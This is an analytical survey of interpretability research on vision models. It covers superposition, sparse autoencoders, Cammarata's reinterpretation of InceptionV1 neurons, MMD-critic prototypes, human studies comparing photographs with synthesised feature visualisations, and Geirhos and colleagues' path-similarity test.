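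Large layers can represent many more features because the features' directions overlap less. InceptionV1's last layer before the logits outputs 1,024 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. A unit that reads one feature therefore picks up only about 3% of the strength of another. If 100 other features are active at once, the errors partly cancel but still add up to about 30%, which is why the hypothesis requires each feature to be active only rarely.

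If two features share a neuron only because they don't interfere with each other, the network could have paired them in many other ways, and a researcher learns almost nothing from the pairing. *Zoom In* supported the hypothesis with a circuit, meaning a group of units and the weights that connect them. One unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by their windows and wheels. Its output appeared to spread over several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later use.

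Mixed neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. If cats raise the activation of neurons A and B, while cars raise A and lower B, then A responds to both cats and cars, even though two neurons are enough to represent two features separately. Rotating the axes would separate the features perfectly.

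### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the mixture. Its best-known use is on a language model, in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but the method is the same for images. It takes the activations **a** of a layer, converts them into a much longer list **f**, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

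**f** = max(0, *W*ₑ**a** + **b**ₑ)
**â** = *W*_d**f** + **b**_d

Each column of *W*_d is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of **f** tells how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

‖**a** − **â**‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many entries. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of **f**, setting the rest to zero.

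In the example with the cat, the flute and the car, the dictionary could contain three directions of length 1, with (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for flutes and (0.71, 0.71) for cars. The activations (1, 1) can then be reconstructed exactly from the cat and flute entries at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2*λ*, or from the car entry alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Because the penalty is lower for the car entry, the autoencoder is trained to use it. This is correct for almost every photograph in the example, but not for the cat next to a flute, because the autoencoder relies on the same assumption as the hypothesis, that few features are present at once.

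Several researchers have applied the method to InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers, where individual neurons detect curves at various angles but leave some angles uncovered. The autoencoders found curve detectors for some of the missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. The new curve detectors are fairly good evidence for the method, because the known detectors indicated in advance what the missing ones should look like. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied the blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the layer containing neuron 55, and found that related features tend to gather in one of the network's parallel branches, especially the one with 5×5 filters. This suggests that the network doesn't distribute its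 features arbitrarily, although superposition could still occur within a branch.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to vision transformers and analysed about 6,600 features from all layers. Each transformer block adds its output to a running vector for each patch, called the residual stream, much as a ResNet block passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*. Kim and colleagues replaced the transformer's computations with interpretable features in this stream, so that one can trace how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. They found a progression from low-level patterns to high-level meanings, similar to the one in InceptionV1. They also found specialised features for curves and for positions in the picture, which a transformer has to learn from data.

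A sparse autoencoder always returns a dictionary of features, whether or not the network uses them. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can also score well on common aggregate measures, so a good score doesn't prove that the network has learned the features. Cleaner features don't necessarily help viewers either. Colin and colleagues tested whether they do, using human participants and six transformers.

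A feature may also need more than one direction. The notes for *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describe a newer kind of tool that represents a rabbit in a vision model by a few dimensions together, with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks, the activations in such a group of dimensions move with it. A dictionary of single directions would have to split that movement into separate entries, which might look like unrelated features.

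### The case that InceptionV1 was misread

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues in the essay that the things a neuron responds to belong together for reasons a person can follow, so researchers can study the network directly without untangling it first. Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron has one simple meaning, and calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

Its argument begins with the two famous examples. On the new reading, neuron 55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this reading. They adjusted the restrictions on feature visualisation to keep the optimisation close to the way real images activate the network. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's value most, not just what raises it. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering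 fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of fireboats raise it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

According to the essay, as 高 reports it, the older pictures showed whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the optimisation can push the activation higher by adding bits of them. This is plausible, since 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds and Olah and colleagues warned in 2017 that diverse visualisations can contain unrelated details. The foxes also fit, since they were among the things that *Feature Visualization* had found for this kind of neuron. The evidence from round objects needs more care because InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero, so later layers can't tell a ball, which pushes the neuron far below zero, from a blank wall, which leaves it at zero. The negative values show what the neuron's weights compute, but they never reach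 the rest of the network.

The re-examined "dog" units in the car circuit respond to pose. According to 高, they detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and symmetrically. Cammarata's team followed gradients through the circuit and switched off parts of it, and concluded that information about a forward-facing car passes through these units to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the particular combination in which the car was supposedly stored. This is a serious objection because storing a feature this way is useless if the network never retrieves it. The car circuit was also the only one that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

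When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easily interpretable when the architecture has the kind of ordinary improvements engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn, with model size and training data unchanged. 高 reports the same range for the last layers of the modern vision models the team tested, including ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

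This comparison is the best evidence in the essay. Superposition is supposed to arise because a network has too few neurons for its features. If the mixtures disappear while the number of neurons and the training pictures stay the same, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main cause. A clean arrangement may be easiest in the last layer, where 1,024 neurons serve 1,000 classes, but Cammarata describes the improved network as broadly legible throughout. Cammarata also trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while neurons in the larger versions divided the category more finely. Under the superposition hypothesis, the smaller versions should have had odder mixtures.

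A harsher test used mixed3b, an early block that handles curves and other simple shapes. According to 高, Cammarata cut its 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for different angles. If a network ever combines unrelated features in one neuron, a bottleneck like this should force it to, but the choice of layer weakens the result somewhat. Superposition works only for features that rarely occur together, and curves occur in nearly every photograph, so defenders of superposition might not have expected to find it in this block.

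For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses out of its existing ones. In the essay's example, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends to other yellow things and to round ones, then to things found in flower fields, including dogs, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, but someone who had watched it during training could explain each step. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and reports that even its least legible neurons had developed by extending to related things. The essay argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies instead to sparse autoencoders, whose features reportedly responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This is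 hard to reconcile with the cleaner parts Gorton found, though the two may not have studied the same layers or measured the same thing.

The published replies are mostly about the field as a whole. A Newsroom America article (2026) summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage reports three. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. None of these replies addresses the V shape or the retrained network. Cammarata said that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

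### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about what counts as one job. Neuron 55 has one job if it is described as responding to "V shapes", but two if it is described as responding to "cats and cars". In O'Mahony's tree diagrams, a slightly different cut also changes the count. *Zoom In* and Cammarata's essay both rely on people's judgement here, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) names the subjectivity of such judgements as one of the two main problems in studying single neurons. A broad enough description will fit any set of images, so what a description rules out matters more than whether it covers the top images. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model and avoided the question of meaning by grouping a neuron's activations according to the neurons that drive them and the neurons that use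 them. It found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest.

The other point of disagreement is how weak an activation can be and still count. Suppose a unit is active for 1,000 photographs. Fifty show cats and produce an activation of 5, while the other 950 show various other things and produce 0.5. Judged by its strongest activations, this is a cat neuron, but cats make up only 5% of the photographs it responds to and 34% of its total activation. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job changes with this threshold, and treats any single score as a rough guide. Whether the weak activations matter depends on what the next layer does with them. If its units have large negative biases, an input of 0.5 may never have any effect, but many weak inputs from different neurons could also add up to something important, which is what superposition would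 look like. The evidence from other language models is mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, while *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest of one family of models needs about twenty times as many neurons at each step as the smallest.

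For neuron 55, a set of photographs chosen in advance could decide between the two readings, because they make opposite predictions for some of them:

| New photograph | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| Flame tapering to a point | High | Low |
| Car with a rounded front | Low | High |
| Cat with a round face, seen from the front | Low | High |
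| Fox with a pointed face | High | Possibly high |

The flames and fireboats in 高's account are already evidence for the V shape. Photographs of rounded cars and round-faced cats would be a harder test, particularly if they covered the neuron's whole range of activations, not only the highest. Tracing would also help check the cause. If the new reading is right, a pointed car and a pointed fox should activate the neuron largely through the same lower units.

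Deciding the question for a whole network would take a larger version of the same experiment. Researchers could write a short description of each neuron from one set of photographs, and other people could use it to predict whether the neuron activates strongly or weakly on a new set. They could do the same for sparse autoencoder features and for random directions, with descriptions of equal length. If people predicted neurons as accurately as autoencoder features, and much more accurately than random directions, there would be little reason to decompose the network into features first. Another test would be to retrain the network from a different random start. Cars should be paired with other pointed things again if Cammarata is right, but with something else, perhaps flutes or broccoli, if networks pair features arbitrarily.

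## Real example images and synthetic ones: what people learn from each

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict how it will respond to photographs they haven't seen. Since 2020, several teams have used this test to compare synthesised images with example prototypes, which are real images from a dataset. The real images did at least as well as the synthesised ones in every comparison, although the first team had included them only as a baseline.

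*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation by a subtraction:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 80% of the time with an explanation and 60% without it, its utility is 20 percentage points. People can often guess well from the picture alone, so a high score means little until someone measures how well they do without the explanation.

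### Choosing examples for a unit

Researchers usually illustrate a unit with the photographs that activate it most. For a channel, the studies below first averaged its activation map to one number. Many researchers also show the photographs that activate the unit or channel least, so that viewers can compare the two sets.

Features rarely appear alone in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show whole birds. A synthesised image should in principle contain only what raises the activation, which is the main reason to expect it to be more informative than a photograph.

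### Choosing examples for a dataset: MMD-critic

Example prototypes can also represent a whole dataset or class. Picking the most typical images one by one doesn't work well, because they tend to look alike. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which selects a small set of images that together resemble the whole dataset, then adds "criticisms", images that the set represents badly.

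The method needs a measure of similarity between two images, called a kernel. A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *y*‖²), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. For a dataset of *n* images *x* and a set of *m* prototypes *s*, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

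where each sum runs over all pairs. The average similarity within the dataset is the same whichever prototypes one picks. The method therefore has to make the prototypes similar to the data (relevance) but not to each other (redundancy).

As an invented example, take ten photographs labelled "academic gown". Five show graduates, four show judges and one shows a gown on a hanger. Two different photographs of the same type have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different types 0.1. The average similarity within the dataset is then 0.414, and the possible pairs of prototypes that include a graduate compare as follows:

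| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduates | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.374 |
| Graduate and judge | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Graduate and hanger | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.304 |

Two graduates have the highest relevance, but they mostly duplicate each other, so a graduate and a judge represent the dataset best.

Trying every possible set of prototypes is impractical on a real dataset, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten images out of a thousand. MMD-critic instead searches greedily, starting with no prototypes and repeatedly adding the image that lowers the discrepancy most. In the example, it picks a graduate first because a single graduate gives a discrepancy of 0.474, compared with 0.614 for a judge and 1.034 for the hanger. It then adds a judge.

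Greedy search can miss the best set, but Kim and colleagues proved a limit on how much it loses under certain conditions. If adding an image never lowers the score (relevance minus redundancy), and helps less the more images the set already contains, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score. One condition for this, given in journal-club slides about the paper (Jitkrittum, 2017), is that no two different images have a similarity above 1/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3), if each image's similarity to itself is 1. For ten images that maximum is about 0.0008, so the guarantee doesn't cover the gown example, although greedy search still finds the best pair there. A kernel that met this condition would treat almost any two photographs as unrelated, so it would be of little use for finding typical ones.

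To find criticisms, the method computes a witness function for every remaining image:

*f*(*x*) = average similarity of *x* to the dataset − average similarity of *x* to the prototypes

The other graduates have values of 0.02, the other judges −0.05 and the gown on the hanger 0.09. MMD-critic picks the images whose values are furthest from zero, so the gown on the hanger becomes the first criticism. A large negative value would also qualify, because it means the prototypes over-represent that kind of image. To stop the criticisms from duplicating each other, the method adds the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix to their combined score. The determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for two images with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.99 for two with a similarity of 0.1, so the added term is larger for the less similar pair.

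Kim and colleagues tested the method on people with animal photographs from ImageNet. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to assign a new photograph to one of them. The groups appeared in four versions:

| Images shown for each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
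| Random images, equally many | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large unsorted collection | 56% | 1.86 |

This was a pilot study with four participants, or three according to Kim and colleagues' slides. Each answered 18 questions that counted. If these were spread evenly over the four versions, each version got about 18 answers, and criticisms beat prototypes alone by roughly two answers. The advantage over random images is larger and more believable, but it still comes from very few people.

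A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another objected that the method resembles outlier selection, but the paper doesn't compare it with any outlier method. Kim and colleagues list such a comparison as future work in their slides.

The test also measured how well people learned the groups in a dataset, not how a classifier recognises them. The method compared the ImageNet photographs by the 2,048 numbers a ResNet computed for each, but similarity in those numbers doesn't show which of them decide a label. If nearly all prototypes for "academic gown" include a face, a developer has found a possible spurious correlation in the data, but the prototypes don't show whether the classifier relies on it.

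*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) built on MMD-critic by introducing ProtoDash, which also gives each prototype a weight, so that a prototype showing a graduate could count for more than one showing a judge. MMD-critic is still available in current software, as DEEL's *MMDCritic* documentation shows.

### Natural images beat the 2017 visualisations

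*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of whether people can predict activations inside a network. Participants saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly, while the other activated it very weakly. For reference, they also saw nine images with very high activations for that channel and nine with very low ones. These were either ImageNet photographs or images synthesised with the 2017 method.

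In the main experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesised images. Without any examples they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the synthesised images did help. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. Several described the synthesised images as exhausting to understand.

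A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew such networks. It also varied the number of example images participants saw. With a single strongly activating example and no weak ones, they scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthesised images. With all eighteen examples, the scores were 91% and 72%. Borowski and colleagues also found similar results for channels that looked especially interpretable and for randomly chosen ones, which makes it less likely that the synthesised images did badly because of an unlucky choice of channels.

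The example photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by saying that developers want to know how a network treats real pictures, which is a good reason. But the task lets people succeed without identifying the feature. If all the examples for the feather unit show birds, and one of the two new photographs does too, a participant can match the birds without thinking about feathers.

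### Which part of the picture matters

The same group's next experiment removed this shortcut by using two copies of one photograph. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered, about 16% of the picture. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more.

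This should have suited synthesised images. If a channel responds to a dog's eyes, a good visualisation would show eyes alone, while photographs would show eyes together with the rest of the face. Fifty online participants in each of five groups gave these results:

| Examples shown | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthesised images, or nine photographs blurred outside the key area | 66–67% |

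Each kind of example improved people's accuracy by only about seven points. People could often guess correctly without examples, perhaps because a square covering the sky usually matters less than one covering a dog's head. Showing both photographs and synthesised images was no better than showing either alone, although the margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

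### Nine models and harder questions

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task on nine models to find out whether larger models and larger datasets had made units easier to interpret. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. For each model and type of example, 63 online participants answered 40 questions each, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 units. After quality checks, 76,000 answers remained.

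With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Synthesised images helped less than photographs on every model where the team tried them. The team didn't try synthesised images on vision transformers because the only available method seemed to rely on a random search for activating images.

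Networks trained to resist adversarial examples should produce less noise during optimisation. Synthesised images from a ResNet-50 trained this way helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but less than photographs did.

These scores came from very easy questions, because the two photographs were among the most extreme in ImageNet's training set, so the team repeated the test on two ResNet-50s with less extreme pairs. In the least extreme pairs, the strong photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of all photographs did. With those pairs, scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthesised images.

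People who have seen a unit's top images can therefore recognise other top images, but they know little about the unit's ordinary behaviour. This may be because the weaker photographs activated the unit for a different reason than the examples did. The team checked for this and found that activations formed one smooth distribution, without separate peaks. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a unit that responds to cats and cars about equally would also produce such a distribution.

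Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) avoids this with an automated score that correlates well with the human results.

All three human studies used the 2017 recipe or a version of it. MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, has since done better than that recipe in its makers' own user study, so the gap between synthesised images and photographs may now be smaller.

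### A shortcut in the two-choice task

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues reported that people can partly solve the two-photograph task without knowing what activates a unit. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the answer must be the other one. To measure the effect of this shortcut, the researchers kept the weak examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These replacements carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong examples should have scored 50%.

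They scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants). Subtracting these baselines from the 2023 scores reverses the ranking of the two models:

| Model | 2023 score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 57% |

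The control is good evidence that raw scores from different models aren't comparable, but much weaker evidence that the transformer is easier to interpret. The last column divides each difference by the number of points available above the baseline (23 out of 40 for the ResNet), and by that measure the models tie. The transformer's 3.4-point lead is also barely larger than the error of about 3 points from the two baselines, and the 2023 scores add more uncertainty. Finally, the weak examples were part of the explanation, since someone who learns that a unit doesn't detect corn has learned something minor but true about it.

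The shortcut might also have helped participants do better with photographs than with synthesised images, because corn is easier to recognise in a photograph. But it can't be the whole reason, since participants in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment also did better with photographs when they saw a single strong example and no weak ones.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two pictures with two open tasks. In one, participants clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

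The study compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders to avoid neurons that respond to several things. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and, for each model, selected the three features that contributed most to its classification of that photograph. For every feature, participants saw a MACO image, the nine photographs that activated it strongly, and nine heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active.

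To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heat map of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *p*_μ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ
*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ)/(1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

Colin and colleagues treat a localizability score of 0.5 as chance, but strictly it is the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. If 70% of the pixels have below-average activation, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25, so random clicks would average only 0.40. Random clicks score lowest when a feature is active in just a small area, so the formula doesn't give models with compact features an advantage.

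A bigger gap in the design is that no group clicked without seeing an explanation. The features mattered for classifying the pictures, so many of them probably lay on the main object. People who just clicked on that object might have scored well above 0.5. In the 2021 experiment, people who guessed from the photograph alone scored 60%.

The descriptions received two scores, one for plausibility and one for agreement. CLIP scored plausibility by comparing each description with crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong features averaged 0.19, and actual scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35. A language model scored agreement by measuring how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives localizability on a scale of 0 to 100.

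| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures of understanding. DINOv2's result is the most worrying for anyone who judges explanations by eye, because people were more confident about its features than about any other model's, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but they don't track differences in understanding. Other researchers have used DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

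Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. But ViT-B is the only supervised model of that size in the study, so the comparison depends heavily on one network. The way features were selected may also have favoured ViT-B, since features that matter for classifying ImageNet photographs may be easier to name in a network trained on labels.

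The size of ViT-B's lead also depends on the heat maps. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heat maps produced by a different method. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second to fourth. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom under both methods, so their low scores are the more reliable part of the result.

### Are capable models harder to interpret?

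Colin and colleagues also asked whether models that perform better are harder to interpret. They found no significant correlation on any of three tasks and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation among six models is significant at the usual 5% level only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.81.

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
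|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing a picture into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

The correlation of −0.77 has a *p*-value of 0.072. By a standard approximation, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.97 to 0.11, a range that includes both a very strong trade-off and no relation. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study with six models would miss it nearly four times out of five. All six correlations for the first two tasks are negative. They aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same six models, but they suggest a trade-off more than a lack of any relation. Colin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that testing only six models limits their statistical power.

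DINOv3 is some evidence against a strict trade-off, because it is among the most capable of the six and scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. Its training explicitly encourages local features, which are active in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured this property with the formula

*H* = (√*n* − ‖**x**‖₁/‖**x**‖₂)/(√*n* − 1)

where **x** lists the *n* values of a heat map, ‖**x**‖₁ is their sum and ‖**x**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A map of four pixels with values 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, one with values 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0.59, and four equal values give 0.

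Locality correlated with all three measures of understanding, at 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. It makes sense that people find it easier to point to and name something confined to one spot. Models that group objects into broad categories as people do also scored higher, but this was significant on only one of two datasets. These correlations all rest on the same six models, and the team tested about thirty correlations, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The plausibility result is too strong to dismiss as chance, but other differences between the models could explain it.

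Participants always saw the MACO images together with the photographs and heat maps. The MACO images may also have affected the ranking if they work better on some of the six models than on others. Measuring their contribution would require a second group who see the same features without the MACO images.

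## Whether synthetic images are processed like photographs: the test by Geirhos and colleagues

People may have learned less from synthesised images than from photographs because the network processes the two differently. Geirhos and colleagues suggested this explanation in *Don't trust your eyes* and introduced a way to test for such differences. They synthesised images for a class, fed them back into the network, and checked layer by layer whether the images activated the same units as photographs of that class. They also proved that a user who knows a unit's maximum and minimum responses, and the images that produce them, may be unable to predict how the unit responds to any other image.

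### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test measures path similarity, which is how similar two images' activations are in each layer. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to class logits of InceptionV1 because the class each logit should respond to is known. If the image synthesised for "academic gown" shows the features the network uses to recognise gowns, it should activate the units for cloth and sleeves much as a photograph of a gown does.

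To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks a layer's activations from highest to lowest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of activations and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of activation *i*. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Only the order counts, so a synthesised image loses nothing by producing larger activations than photographs do.

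In an invented layer with five units, the activations might be as follows, with ranks in brackets:

| Unit | Gown photo A | Gown photo B | Flute photo | Synthesised gown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 5.0 (1) | 6.0 (1) | 2.0 (3) | 9.0 (1) |
| Face | 4.0 (2) | 2.5 (3) | 4.0 (1) | 3.0 (3) |
| Cap | 3.0 (3) | 3.5 (2) | 0.2 (5) | 0.4 (5) |
| Grass | 2.0 (4) | 1.0 (4) | 1.0 (4) | 1.0 (4) |
| Stripes | 0.5 (5) | 0.2 (5) | 3.0 (2) | 8.0 (2) |
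| **Correlation with photo A** | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Geirhos and colleagues then put the correlations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes:

score = (*s*_synthesised − *s*_different) / (*s*_same − *s*_different)

The synthesised gown scores (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, which is much closer to the score of an unrelated photograph than to that of another gown.

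InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 activations per image, and one comparison in that layer took about a third of a second. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all of ImageNet's validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. They therefore picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each with the 2017 recipe, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

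### The result for InceptionV1

The synthesised images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that they were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of a different class were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, showed the same pattern.

The similarity between synthetic images and photographs almost inevitably rises somewhat in the last layers, because the optimisation raises a logit and so has to raise the activations that have large weights in that logit. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in a late layer don't show that the network processed both images along the same path.

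Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. They are concerned with the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had found detectors for parts of objects. An image that explains how the network recognises gowns should activate the same part detectors as a photograph of a gown, but the synthesised images didn't do this in much of the network.

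A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed the test only because they look unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class in either set were processed much more similarly than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph. The researchers concluded that an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the failure.

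This control is weaker than it looks because both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar set, whereas a synthesised image differs in style from the photograph it is compared with. A closer control would compare drawings of gowns with photographs of gowns. If the drawings also scored near 0, a low score might reflect an unusual style more than a wrong account of the class.

The scale can also exaggerate small differences. Tagade and Rumbelow later compared photographs with the average activations of a class in InceptionV1, and found a mean correlation of 0.50 for photographs of that class and 0.40 for photographs of others. The two values were close in most layers and separated sharply only near the end. If they were 0.42 and 0.40 in an early layer, a change of 0.02 would move an image from one end of the scale to the other. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the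 gap was below 0.01, but activations in the early layers are still weak evidence of whether an image belongs to its class, so the low scores in the middle layers matter more.

### What passing or failing the check means

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic synthesised image of a cow on grass would pass the check because it would activate the network much as those photographs do, but the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

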